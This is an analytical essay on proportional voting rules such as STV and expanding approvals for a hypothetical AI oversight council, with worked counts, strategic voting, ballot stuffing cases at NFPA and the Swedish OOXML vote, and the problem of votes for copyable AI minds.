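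Suppose 25 of the 45 large-developer voters rank A1 first, L1 second and L2 third, while the other 20 rank L1 first, L2 second and C1 third. Only those 20 form a solid coalition for L1 and L2, one voter too few for a guaranteed seat. The robust version starts with two seats for all 45 voters and subtracts one because of A1, so L1 or L2 must still win. In the count, A1 has 34 first preferences, including the nine auditors' votes, which is 13 more than the quota. About ten of those surplus votes go to L1, who rises from 20 votes to about 30 and wins a seat.

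The 24 civil society voters get nothing from this. They start with one seat and lose it because of A1. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that no rule can promise a smaller deduction in every election, so a group with little more than a quota has no margin for disagreement, though larger groups have some.

### The expanding approvals rule

Aziz and Lee proposed the expanding approvals rule as an alternative to STV. As in STV, each voter has one vote. A ballot at first supports only its top candidate, then its top two, then its top three, and so on. Whenever a candidate's supporters together have a quota of unused votes, that candidate wins, which uses up a quota of their votes. No candidate is eliminated, so one with few first preferences can still win later with support from second and third choices.

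With the six crossover ballots, the rule works like this:

- On first choices, L1 and O1 reach the quota of 21 and win. Their supporters have nine votes and one vote left.
- When second choices come in, C1 has 27 votes: 13 from C1's own supporters, five from C2's and nine from the auditors. L2 and C2 have 24 each, and A1 has 16.
- C1 has the most and wins the third seat. L2 still has 24 and wins the fourth.

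Civil society keeps its seat, and would keep it even if the rule took C2 before C1, because both have a quota at that point and A1 doesn't.

Brill and Peters proved that this rule always satisfies rank-PJR+. Aziz and Lee point out that it also lets voters rank candidates equally and avoids some cases where a candidate can lose because a voter ranked them higher. On theoretical grounds, it looked better than STV.

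On the Scottish ballots, however, the rule reached the best possible score on Bardal and colleagues' graded measure in 677 elections, compared with 856 for Scottish STV. It also did worse on their graded versions of three other criteria, including local stability. Truncated ballots are probably part of the reason, since a ballot with one name has no second choice to bring in. On the completed ballots, the rule did better than STV on two of the four measures, though not on the one based on solid coalitions.

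The expanding approvals rule is also more sensitive than STV to which candidates stand. Brubach and colleagues found spoilers in 49 of 999 elections under Scottish STV and in 125 or 215 under the expanding approvals rule, depending on how it treated candidates a voter left unranked. In at least 580 elections under this rule, some losing candidate could have won if a near-copy had also stood and every voter who ranked that candidate had put the copy just below. The copy moves lower-ranked rivals down a place, so the rule counts their support later. An organisation with enough money to nominate extra candidates could exploit this.

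The rule also fails the robust criterion that STV satisfies. In Micha and Kizilkaya's counterexample, eight voters fill four seats, and six of them are enough for three seats even with the Hare threshold. Five of the six rank a, b and x as their top three. The sixth ranks x first and c second. The rule elects a and b on first choices, then uses the sixth voter's vote for c, although that voter prefers x, who is still available. This leaves the six with too few votes to elect x.

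Micha and Kizilkaya propose a modified rule that meets both criteria. It reserves enough of each group's votes to win the seats the group can still claim. The computation required rises steeply with the number of seats, but might be manageable for a council of four. The result would be harder to explain to the losers than the result of an STV count.

### Stakeholders who agree on some questions

Party labels give Scottish voters a reason to rank a party's candidates together. In Midlothian, 77% of Labour's first-preference voters and 79% of the SNP's were in their party's solid coalition, and in the Glasgow ward about 82% of Labour's were. An equally loyal stakeholder group would need about 26 to 28 supporters, instead of 21, to be sure of a seat on the example council, and civil society has 24. Two wards are too few to establish an exact number, but groups without party labels would probably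 be less loyal.

People with a stake in AI also have good reasons to support candidates from other groups. A start-up that agrees with civil society on disclosure and with the large developers on licensing has to combine both views in a single ranking. If it cares more about disclosure, it might rank civil society's candidates higher, while another start-up with the same opinions might care more about licensing and do the reverse. A sector's claim to seats could therefore be much smaller than its share of the membership.

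Voters who agree on a single question could find it even harder to win a seat. Suppose people in every sector want developers to disclose more, and each ranks a favourite from their own sector first and the same campaigner second. STV might eliminate the campaigner early for lack of first preferences, as it did with b. The expanding approvals rule would give the campaigner a better chance.

When a group loses a seat in this way, the seat may go to a candidate whom the group's members rank fairly high. How well that candidate represents them depends on the issue. A1 would presumably vote with civil society for compulsory audits. But auditors have clients who value confidentiality, so A1 might well oppose publishing the findings, and the 24 civil society voters would then have nobody on the council to argue for publication.

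AI systems might fill in their ballots more uniformly than Scottish voters do, which would make solid coalitions larger. Adding seats is a simpler remedy. With five seats on the example council, the quota would be 17, so the 18 voters who still rank C1 and C2 above all other candidates would be sure to elect a member however the other six voted.

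## Strategic voting and vote management

In the counts so far, every ballot was an honest ranking, but a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking candidates in a false order. A party can also gain by spreading its supporters' first preferences evenly over its candidates, which is called vote management, or by nominating more or fewer people. Only the false ranking necessarily misstates a voter's preferences. A supporter who likes both of a party's candidates may not mind which one to put first, and a party doesn't mislead anyone by nominating two people instead of three.

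### What the impossibility theorems cover

No reasonable voting rule is completely safe from false rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows this for elections with one winner and at least three candidates, where voters may rank the candidates in any order. If every candidate could win with the right ballots and the rule leaves nothing to chance, some voter can sometimes gain by ranking candidates falsely, unless one fixed voter always decides the result. Single-seat STV falls under this theorem.

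When an election fills several seats, it is harder to say what counts as a gain. Lieberman and Jones point out that a ranking of six candidates is not enough to tell whether the voter would prefer a council with their first and last choices or one with their second and fourth. Peters (2021) avoided this problem in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* by studying approval ballots, on which voters mark the candidates they accept without ranking them. A voter clearly gains if voting strategically adds an approved candidate to the winners without removing any other approved candidate.

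Peters proved that no rule for approval ballots can both prevent such gains and be proportional, even with very weak versions of both requirements. The theorem applies when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. It also assumes that the rule never elects someone nobody approves. If proportionality is defined by the Droop quota, the theorem holds for any number of voters that is at least the square of the number of seats, which is 16 for a council of four.

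The core of the proof is an election with three voters, three seats and four candidates. Voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 only c, and voter 3 only d. Proportionality requires c and d to win, and the third seat goes to a or b, say a. Suppose voter 2 instead approves both a and c. The rule must still elect a and c, or voter 2 could get both elected by hiding approval of a. Next, suppose voter 1 approves only b. Proportionality now requires b and d to win. The third winner must be c, because if it were a, voter 1 could have got both a and b elected in the previous election by hiding approval of a. Peters repeats this reasoning until it contradicts the assumption that a won at the start. A computer found the proof, but a person can check it in a few minutes.

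Approval voting, which elects the candidates with the most approvals, is safe in Peters's sense but lets a majority take every seat. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, found the same conflict when voters approve whole parties. Lee (2018), in *Representing the Insincere*, asked whether the result could be proportional when everyone votes strategically. Lee designed a rule for approval ballots that always has at least one stable pattern of strategic voting that gives a proportional result, but proved that no rule makes every stable pattern proportional. Opinion polls might help voters settle on a proportional one.

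None of these results for several seats covers ranked ballots. For STV, worked examples are enough to show that strategic voting can succeed.

### Ranking a sure winner lower

A free rider is a voter who avoids using their vote on a candidate who will win without it. The economist Aanund Hylland described the simplest method, which is to leave that candidate off the ballot or rank them lower.

Suppose 100 voters fill two seats, so the quota is 34. Everyone's favourite is A, but 49 voters prefer B to C and 51 prefer C to B. If 24 of the 49 who prefer B to C rank B first and A second, B wins the second seat instead of C.

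| | Honest ballots | 24 voters put B first |
|---|---|---|
| A's first preferences | 100 | 76 |
| A's surplus | 66 | 42 |
| B after A's surplus | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| C after A's surplus | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Second seat | C | B |

A wins either way. On honest ballots, part of the vote of each of B's 49 sympathisers goes to electing A, and B falls just behind C. The 24 free riders leave A's election to the other voters and give B their votes at full value. A Meek count would elect the same pairs of candidates, so it does not prevent this tactic.

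*A House Monotone, Coherent, and Droop Proportional Ranked Candidate Voting Method* (2025), which includes the version of this election with 24 free riders, describes top-down Phragmén, a rule that elects A and C on those ballots. It counts A's seat towards those 24 voters' representation even though they ranked A second. But no rule can both resist this kind of free riding and satisfy later-no-harm, a property of STV that lets voters add lower preferences without hurting the candidates they ranked higher.

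Nobody can count these free riders from the ballots, because a tactical vote for B looks the same as a sincere one. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 1919, Albert Todd, a well-regarded member of the city commission, came eleventh on first preferences with 3.4% but still won the last of seven seats. *Free Riding and Vote Management under Proportional Representation* (Schulze, 2011) quotes a contemporary account that many supporters had thought Todd safe and put someone else first. That is plausible, but Todd may simply have been many voters' second choice. Schulze knew of no study that had measured the effect.

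Voters had unusually good information about which candidates were safe in Canadian cities that elected their councils by STV every year, in a single district. Schulze (*Voting matters*, 2004) reports that first preferences there usually went to a group of about equally strong candidates, one more than the number of seats, which is roughly what widespread free riding would produce. An AI oversight body elected by a few hundred organisations that knew each other well could be similar.

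### Ranking a hopeless candidate first

Woodall described another form of free riding, which uses a candidate who is certain to lose. In most STV counts, candidates receive no more votes once they are elected. A voter can therefore rank a hopeless candidate first and a sure winner second. By the time the hopeless candidate is eliminated, the sure winner already has a seat, so the ballot passes to the third choice at full value.

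Lieberman and Jones give an example with eight voters, two seats and a quota of three. Voter 1's honest ranking is a, b, d. One other voter ranks a, b; three rank only a; one ranks only b; and two rank only c. Voter 1 can elect b by ranking d, a, b instead.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: first preferences | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest: after a's surplus | 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| False: first preferences | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
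| False: after a's surplus | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| False: after d drops out | 3 | 2.25 | 2 | – |

On the honest ballots, a has a surplus of two votes, so each of a's five ballots transfers 0.4 of a vote. Two of those ballots go to b, who ends with 1.8 votes and loses to c. With the false ballot, a still wins easily. Voter 1's ballot counts for d until d is eliminated, then passes over a, who is already elected, and gives b a whole vote. This puts b ahead of c by a quarter of a vote.

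The Meek count blocks this because elected candidates still receive votes. When d drops out, voter 1's ballot goes to a, who keeps part of it and passes the rest to b. From then on, the ballot counts exactly as if voter 1 had ranked a first. In this example, b would win under Meek with either ballot, because the quota falls to about 2.08 when a's three single-choice ballots run out, and b has about 2.17 votes.

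Voters seem to make little use of this tactic. Schulze looked for it in eight elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 1999 and 2005, where voters could write in any name and so always had a hopeless candidate available. In the 1999 council election, only 28 of 18,613 voters put a write-in candidate first, and 19 of those ranked enough other people for the tactic to work. Such ballots made up about 0.1% or less of the total in all eight elections. Even these voters showed no clear tendency to put a sure winner second.

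One reason may be that the tactic fails if too many people try it. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalled a candidate for the board of Britain's Electoral Reform Society who invited people to use a first preference in this way and nearly won. The tactic is also harder to explain to supporters than leaving out a safe candidate. Still, a new body that counts by computer has no reason to leave the tactic available.

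### How STV compares with other rules

Lieberman and Jones tested the Scottish count, the Meek count and four other methods for ranked ballots. When there are k seats, bloc voting gives one point to each of a voter's top k choices, while k-Borda gives more points for higher places. Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe choose the whole council at once, based on how highly voters rank the member who represents them. Monroe also requires each member to represent the same number of voters.

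Four of the six tests check whether adding or reordering lower choices can harm or help a candidate ranked higher. Another, called "no skipped payment", checks whether a ballot can help a lower choice without first contributing to every winner ranked above it. The last checks whether a voter can gain by swapping their favourite with another candidate.

| Rule | Lower-choice tests passed | No skipped payment | Safe to put favourite first |
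|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish STV | 4 of 4 | No | No |
| Meek count | 4 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Bloc | 1 of 4 | Yes | No |
| k-Borda | 1 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 1 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Monroe | 0 of 4 | No | No |

Lieberman and Jones conclude that both forms of STV are relatively resistant to strategic voting and that Monroe is open to a wide range of tactics. No rule passes the last test. In their example for Scottish STV, one voter out of 154 changes one of the winners by swapping their first two choices. But a rule fails a test if a single counterexample exists, so the table doesn't show how often a tactic would work or backfire.

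### When extra support makes a candidate lose

Under STV, a candidate can lose a seat because some voters rank that candidate higher. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, give an example with 501 voters, two seats and a quota of 168. A and D win on the original ballots, but A loses if six voters who ranked D first and A second put A first instead.

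| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: first preferences | 135 | 143 | 109 | 114 |
| Original: after C drops out | 192 | 155 | – | 154 |
| Changed: first preferences | 141 | 143 | 109 | 108 |
| Changed: after D drops out | 143 | 202 | 156 | – |

With the original ballots, C is eliminated first and most of C's votes go to A. When six voters change their ballots to rank A first, D falls one vote behind C and is eliminated instead. D's supporters mostly prefer B and C, who win both seats, so A loses despite the extra first preferences.

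McCune and Graham-Squire searched the ballots from 1,079 Scottish elections and found 23, or 2.1%, in which a winner would have lost if some voters had ranked them higher. In 17 elections, a losing candidate could have won if some voters had ranked them lower. In 39, some voters could have replaced a winner with a candidate they preferred by not voting. In total, 62 elections had at least one anomaly, including the rare cases in which adding a seat would have made a winner lose. The search could have missed a few.

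In the 2017 election in Shetland's ward 7, one ballot decided the last seat against the preference of the voter who cast it. Campbell won immediately with 299 first preferences, exactly the quota. One of those voters had ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth, but Westlake beat Valente to the last seat. Without that ballot, Campbell would have been one vote short and would have absorbed some of the surplus votes that helped Westlake. Valente would then have finished about an eighth of a vote ahead of Westlake.

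Exploiting this would have taken extraordinary information. Schulze knew of no case in which anyone had used such an anomaly strategically, and considered free riding and vote management the more serious problems. The anomalies are better described as unfairness in close contests. They are also hard to remove. Woodall proved that no rule can combine several forms of monotonicity, the principle that more support should never hurt, with three other properties: lower choices never help higher ones, lower choices never harm higher ones, and majority, which is what the proportionality guarantee requires when there is one seat. STV has all three, so it must violate some forms of monotonicity.

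### Whether manipulation is too hard to compute

STV's reputation for resisting strategy rests partly on a mathematical result. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that finding a successful false ranking is NP-complete, even for one seat and even if the manipulator knows every other ballot. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

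*Complexity of Voting* (Endriss, 2009) sets out the proof for students in two parts. The first is that a proposed ranking is easy to check, by running the count and seeing who wins. The second is that a ranking that makes the manipulator's candidate win is hard to find, which Bartholdi and Orlin show by turning a puzzle already known to be hard into an election. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of sets with three items each, whether some of the sets together contain every item exactly once. In the matching election, pairs of candidates are so close that the manipulator's ballot decides which of each pair drops out first. Each decision corresponds to choosing or rejecting one of the sets, and the manipulator's candidate wins only if the chosen sets solve the puzzle. A quick method for manipulating STV would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

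But this proof concerns the worst case and requires that there be no limit on the number of candidates. The example council has six candidates, so a computer could try all 720 complete rankings in moments. With 20 candidates there are more than two quintillion, but a manipulator doesn't have to try every one. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) notes that hardness results do not rule out shortcuts that work well in practice. In computer experiments with STV, it was easy in almost every election either to find a successful false ranking for one voter or to prove that none existed.

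The stronger protection is that voters rarely know how everyone else will vote. But free riding requires only a good guess about which candidates are safe. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) gives an example with six voters using approval ballots, in which one voter knows only two of the other five ballots but can drop a favourite without risking that candidate's seat. Such certainty is unusual. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) simulated groups that settle several questions by approval voting. They found that free riding helped the free rider more often than it hurt, but that the risk was significant.

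### How parties manage votes and nominations

An Irish party can coordinate its supporters' votes, which they would struggle to do alone, by asking those in one part of a constituency to put one candidate first and those in another part to put a running mate first. Schulze dates the term "vote management" to about 1987 and describes the practice as a normal part of politics wherever STV is used.

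Suppose a party has 38 of 100 votes and two candidates in a four-seat district, where the quota is 21. If all 38 supporters rank the same candidate first, that candidate keeps 21 votes and passes 17 to the other. If they divide evenly, each candidate has 19. When two other parties have each won a seat and their strongest remaining candidate has 18 votes, the party wins one seat in the first case and two in the second. An even split leaves the weaker candidate with more votes whenever the party has between one and two quotas. With two full quotas, the party is sure of both seats however its votes are split.

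Without such a plan, a party can lose a seat, as Labour probably did in Midlothian's ward 2 in 2012. Its two candidates received 1,574 and 525 first preferences, and the Scottish count gave it one seat. With an even split, each candidate would have started with about 1,050, and Labour would probably have won two of the three seats.

Vote management can fail if a party overestimates its support or its supporters ignore the instructions. But as long as the 38 supporters rank both candidates above everyone else, the proportionality guarantee ensures that the party wins the one seat it is owed, however badly it divides their first preferences.

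The guarantee offers no such protection against nominating too few people, because a coalition can win only as many seats as it has candidates. Sinn Féin made this mistake at the 2020 general election, when it nominated only 42 candidates after heavy losses in the 2019 local elections, and 37 of them won. The results published by Trinity College Dublin imply that it had 24.5% of first preferences, more than any other party, but that Fianna Fáil won as many contested seats with 22.2%. Many Sinn Féin surpluses went to other parties because the party had no second candidate in the constituency to receive them.

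In 2024 Sinn Féin ran 71 candidates and won 39 seats with 19.0% of the vote. Its vote share had fallen by more than a fifth since 2020, but its share of the contested seats, in a larger Dáil, fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%. Constituency boundaries and other things had also changed, but the comparison suggests that Sinn Féin would have won more seats in 2020 if it had run more candidates.

A party can also nominate too many candidates. In the 2024 election for Louth County Council, Sinn Féin had the largest share of first preferences but won only seven of the 29 seats, the same number as before. The Irish Times (2024) reported that in some areas the party had split its vote between two or three candidates, and that it would probably have won more seats with fewer. If all the party's supporters had ranked its candidates together at the top, the proportionality guarantee would have protected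 the seats it was owed, even with too many candidates. But some supporters always rank someone from outside the party second, so the party loses votes each time one of its candidates is eliminated. The newspaper's judgement is reasonable, though nobody can be sure how the same people would have voted with fewer candidates.

### What strategy can change on the example council

Solid coalitions are guaranteed all four seats on the example council, however voters outside each coalition vote. Misreporting by other groups therefore can't change how many seats each coalition gets, even if those groups have unlimited computing power.

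Outsiders can still influence which of a coalition's candidates wins, and a few may be enough. Suppose the nine auditors' honest ranking is A1, C2, C1. If they all vote honestly, C2 drops out with 11 votes and C1 takes the civil society seat, as before. But if two of them put C2 first, A1 drops out instead. The other seven auditors' votes then go to C2, who beats C1 by 20 votes to 17. Civil society still has one member, but two outsiders have changed who it is, against the wishes of most civil society voters.

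A coalition can also lose its seat through its own members' tactics. The 22 open-weight voters have one vote more than a quota. If four of them think O1 is safe and rank A1 first to help the auditor, O1 has only 18 first preferences. After the large developers' surplus and then C1's are transferred, A1 has 19 votes and takes the last seat from O1. The four could not have gained from this, because every other seat already belonged to another group. The guarantee does not protect O1 here because it applies only to the ballots people cast, and the four insincere ballots leave the coalition for O1 short of a quota.

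Voters have more scope for strategy when no group is guaranteed a seat. Under honest voting, A1 won the last seat when six of C2's supporters put A1 second. Two of C1's 13 supporters could have won that seat for civil society by falsely ranking C2 first, so that C1 dropped out instead of C2.

In most of the Scottish elections that Bardal and colleagues studied, the proportionality guarantee settled at most one seat by the Hare threshold, which left the other seats open to strategy in principle. Schulze designed a version of STV that allows free riding and vote management only where preventing them would break the Droop guarantee. Its count is much more complicated than Meek's, so a body that wants voters to follow the count may prefer to accept some free riding.

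## Adding voters: members, subsidiaries and copies of AI systems

STV's proportionality guarantee protects a group from other voters' false rankings, but not from extra ballots, which raise the quota. A party cannot add voters to the Irish electoral register by spending money, but voters are easier to add in a body whose members are organisations. A company can enrol each of its subsidiaries as a member, and if AI systems could vote in their own right, whoever ran one could gain votes by copying it at little cost.

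### What extra ballots do to the example council

Suppose the large developers enrol new members who all vote the same way as L1's 30 supporters. The quota rises by one vote for every five ballots they add.

| Extra ballots | Total | Quota | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 23 | The 22 open-weight voters lose their guaranteed seat, but O1 still wins |
| 14 | 114 | 23 | O1 loses the last seat to the auditor, A1, by 23 votes to 22 |
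| 20 | 120 | 25 | The 24 civil society voters lose their guaranteed seat, but C1 still wins |
| 39 | 139 | 28 | The large developers have three full quotas, enough for a third seat |
| 179 | 279 | 56 | The large developers have four full quotas, enough for every seat |

With 14 extra ballots, the large developers still elect only L1 and L2, but they pass 13 surplus votes to A1 instead of three, which brings A1 close to taking O1's seat. A fifteenth ballot raises the quota to 24, so the large developers need more votes to elect L1 and L2, and O1 wins again by 22 votes to 21. With 17 or more extra ballots, O1 always loses.

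The large developers need a third candidate to use their third quota. If they nominate L3 and add 39 ballots, they win three seats, C1 wins the fourth, and the open-weight developers win none.

The same calculation works for any group. A group with g of the V ballots can guarantee itself k of the S seats by adding x ballots, provided that

g + x > k × (V + x) ÷ (S + 1)

This means x must be more than (kV − (S + 1)g) ÷ (S + 1 − k). For a third seat, the large developers need more than (300 − 225) ÷ 2 = 37.5 extra ballots. Because the quota must be a whole number, they actually need 39 rather than 38. A company with no supporters needs more than 100 ÷ 4 = 25 extra ballots for one seat, so it could secure one with 26 subsidiaries.

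STV does make a complete takeover harder. Suppose the council used majority voting instead, with four votes per voter, and the other 55 voters united behind four candidates of their own. The large developers could then win every seat by adding 11 ballots, which would give them 56 of 111. Under STV they would need to add 179.

Voting solidly does not protect a group from added ballots. When the quota is 23, all 22 open-weight voters can rank O1 first and still have no guaranteed seat. They could restore the guarantee by enrolling one more member, but the large developers could then enrol five more. Changing the counting rule would not help if the new rule kept the guarantee, because it would still have to give three seats to a solid coalition with 84 of 139 ballots and three candidates, even if one company filled in 39 of those ballots.

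### Ballots that rank only losers

Extra ballots can change who wins even if they rank none of the winners, because they still count towards the quota. *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* proposes a test called independence of losing voter blocs. A voting rule passes if deleting ballots that rank only losing candidates never changes the winners.

STV fails the test, as it did in East Ayrshire's fifth ward in 2012. Labour's Knapp won a seat immediately with 1,250 votes. Scott, the other Labour candidate, was later eliminated, 3.5 votes behind Ross of the Scottish National Party (SNP). Some voters had ranked only Holden, a Conservative who came last, and so expressed no view on Ross or Scott. Without 20 of their ballots, the quota would have been 828 instead of 833, and Knapp would have passed on five more votes, about four of them to Scott.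 Scott would then have been 0.3 of a vote ahead of Ross and would have won the seat instead.

Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune found such cases in 40 of 1,070 Scottish elections under the Scottish count and in 19 under the Meek count. The Meek count probably produces fewer because its quota falls when ballots run out of choices. Ballots for a sure winner can have a similar effect. In North Ayrshire's eighth ward in 2022, Labour's McDonald would still have won without 199 of the ballots that ranked only McDonald, but removing them would have given the SNP the seat that a Conservative won.

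Someone trying to capture a body could exploit this by adding ballots for a hopeless candidate, which would not reveal the real beneficiary. But the effect is small and hard to control. Extra support can even make a candidate lose. Malcolm Wood lost in Edinburgh in 2022, but would have won a seat if two people who ranked only him had not voted.

Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune conjectured that no rule could both pass their test and satisfy the proportionality guarantee. Aziz and colleagues disproved this with their Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which compares coalitions' claims instead of using a quota. Under this rule, a ballot that ranks no winner never belongs to a coalition whose claim wins a seat.

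This rule would also protect O1 against more extra ballots. If every voter on the example council again ranks all six candidates, and the other 55 ballots rank L1 and L2 last, the large developers need 38 extra ballots to unseat O1, compared with 14 under STV. With 39 extra ballots and a third candidate, they would take O1's seat under either rule.

### Voting under false names

Computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra ballots under other names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer called a rule anonymity-proof if it is false-name-proof and nobody can gain by not voting. Conitzer then identified every anonymity-proof rule that chooses one option and treats all the options alike.

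These rules leave almost everything to chance. With some fixed probability, the winner is a random option. Otherwise, officials draw two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and if anyone disagrees, a coin toss decides between the two.

Extra ballots are useless under such a rule. One voter who prefers the less popular option can turn its certain defeat into a coin toss, but a thousand more ballots from the same person cannot improve its chances further. The rule has to ignore how many people are on each side, because if 60 ballots could beat 40, anyone who could add 21 ballots to the smaller side would gain. The voters in the example council are not unanimous between any two candidates, so such a rule would give each of the six candidates a one-in-six chance, whatever their support.

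Conitzer's result concerns elections with one winner, but the conflict with proportional seats follows from the meaning of proportionality. Larger groups get more seats, so anyone who can make a group look larger can gain, as with the company that has 26 subsidiaries and no other supporters. A body that wants proportional seats therefore has to protect its voter roll, because it cannot solve the problem by changing how it counts votes.

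Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* drops the assumption that extra votes are free. If each one has a cost, a rule can give some weight to the number of votes an option receives, as long as casting an extra vote is never worth the cost. In practice, the cost of an extra vote has sometimes been low.

### How companies enlarged two standards bodies

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the most influential electrical wiring code in the United States. At its 1980 annual meeting, the members present voted by simple majority on whether to allow plastic as well as steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion in the resulting lawsuit, steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The recruits included sales agents,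 executives and the wife of a sales director.

The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for the memberships and expenses of 230 recruits, or about $435 each. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

The association's board rejected an appeal, reasoning that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury nevertheless found the country's largest producer of steel conduit liable for restraining trade and set damages at $3.8 million, before they were tripled by law. The jury also accepted that the company had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, with two justices dissenting, and held that following a private association's rules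 did not by itself make the conduct lawful. The ruling concerned companies that help write a standard for their own market, as AI developers on a standards board would.

NFPA members can now vote only if they joined at least 180 days before the meeting (Hoey, 2021, *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*). For the meeting on 25 June 2026, the deadline was 25 December 2025, according to NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026). This stops a last-minute rush, but companies that plan ahead can still enrol people in time, and few people vote. The NFPA (2026) reported that a motion on its code for filling stations and repair garages passed by 128 votes to 73. The steel companies brought more recruits in 1980 than the 201 people who voted on that motion.

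A similar dispute arose in Sweden in August 2007, when the Swedish Standards Institute voted on whether Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, should become an international standard. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that the number of voting members rose from nine to 34 in two weeks. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) gives the result as 25 in favour and six against, with three abstentions. Joining the working group cost 17,000 kronor (about $2,500), according to *hijacked ooxml vote*.

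McNevin reported that none of the nine original members had voted in favour and that 23 of the new members were Microsoft partners. Microsoft's *Open XML* replied that companies on both sides had joined late and that IBM had urged many of the same partners to vote against the format. But if McNevin's figures are right, all the votes against came from original members. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that Microsoft blamed one employee, who had emailed two partners.

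SIS annulled the vote, and Sweden took no position. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, the official reason was that one participant had voted twice, not that members had joined late. SIS's rules allowed each enterprise only one vote. There was no time for a second vote, and *SIS declares voting invalid* (2007) argued that holding one would only have started a race between the two camps to register new members.

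### Votes for copyable minds

If a company copies an AI system to get more votes, a body can reasonably refuse to count the copies. The question is harder if the copies are persons with interests of their own, as some philosophers think future AI systems could be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that ordinary democratic principles would give such minds political control once they greatly outnumbered humans. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds.

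Bostrom and Shulman also hold that a mind's moral status should not depend on what it is made of or how it came to exist. They argue that beings with equal moral status can still be treated differently for strong practical reasons, such as removing the incentive to make copies illegally, so copies could be given less of a vote. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. One option they mention is making the creator share a vote with the copies.

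STV could handle shared votes easily. Scottish officials already count transferred ballot papers as fractions of a vote, so a member and its nine copies could each cast a paper worth 0.1 of a vote. The example council would still have 100 votes and a quota of 21. But after 20 years of separate experience, a copy might disagree with its creator about almost everything and still have only a tenth of a vote.

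Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, doubts that any simple rule for giving votes to duplicates will work. A duplicate without a vote is not fully equal to the original, but a billionaire who created a million voting duplicates just before an election could swamp it. Even with a seven-year waiting period, like those for immigrants seeking citizenship, duplicates could cause political chaos after a few elections. If each AI person could duplicate only once a year, the population could still grow a thousandfold in ten years. Schwitzgebel considers making reproduction as slow and costly for AI systems as it is for humans, although the AI systems might find this needlessly restrictive.

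Other critics question how Bostrom and Shulman frame the problem. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they confuse minds that each have stronger claims than a human with minds that outweigh humans only because there are more of them. This doesn't affect their argument about voting, which depends only on numbers. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that they adapt human-rights ideas to a future in which the basic categories behind those ideas will no longer apply. This objection is more serious for an election. If minds could divide and merge at will, as in some of Schwitzgebel's examples, nobody could determine the number of voters needed to calculate a quota.

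An AI oversight body can hold an election now, without settling any of this, by giving one ballot to each principal. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an AI system votes, and it gets one ballot however many copies of the system it runs. But if some AI systems have interests of their own, this rule gives them no vote.

### Comparing the remedies

Checking voters' identities stops invented members and double voting, which was SIS's official complaint. It doesn't stop the large developers from adding subsidiaries as voters, because all 39 of their extra members could be real companies with real directors. Limiting each principal to one ballot has the same weakness if each subsidiary counts as a separate principal.

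A limit of one ballot per corporate group would stop a company from gaining votes through its subsidiaries, but the body would have to trace who owns each member and decide how large a stake makes a company part of a group. If the threshold were 50%, a developer could hold 49% of each new member, and each would still get its own ballot. The limit also would not have stopped Microsoft's partners from joining SIS, since they were separate businesses with their own reasons to help.

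A more generous limit is much weaker. Suppose each of the 100 voters on the example council is a separate owner and may hold two ballots. If only the 45 large developers use their second ballots, they add 45 ballots, more than the 39 they need for a third seat. If everyone does, there are 200 ballots and a quota of 41, so the open-weight developers' 44 ballots still guarantee them a seat. The limit would therefore favour whichever group used its second ballots most.

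A membership fee high enough to deter a large developer would probably also shut out most campaigners and many small auditors. At the Swedish price, 39 memberships would cost about $97,500, less than a third of what the Agentic AI Foundation charges each year for a guaranteed board seat.

Separate electorates with fixed seats limit the damage from added voters without tracing owners. Suppose again that the 67 company voters elect two members of the example council, and the 33 voters from civil society and the auditors elect the other two. The large developers cannot affect the second pair of seats, however many subsidiaries they enrol as companies. But within the company electorate, L2 and O1 tied for the last seat with 22 votes each, so one extra ballot for L1 would give L2 another surplus vote and the seat. The open-weight developers would then have no member.

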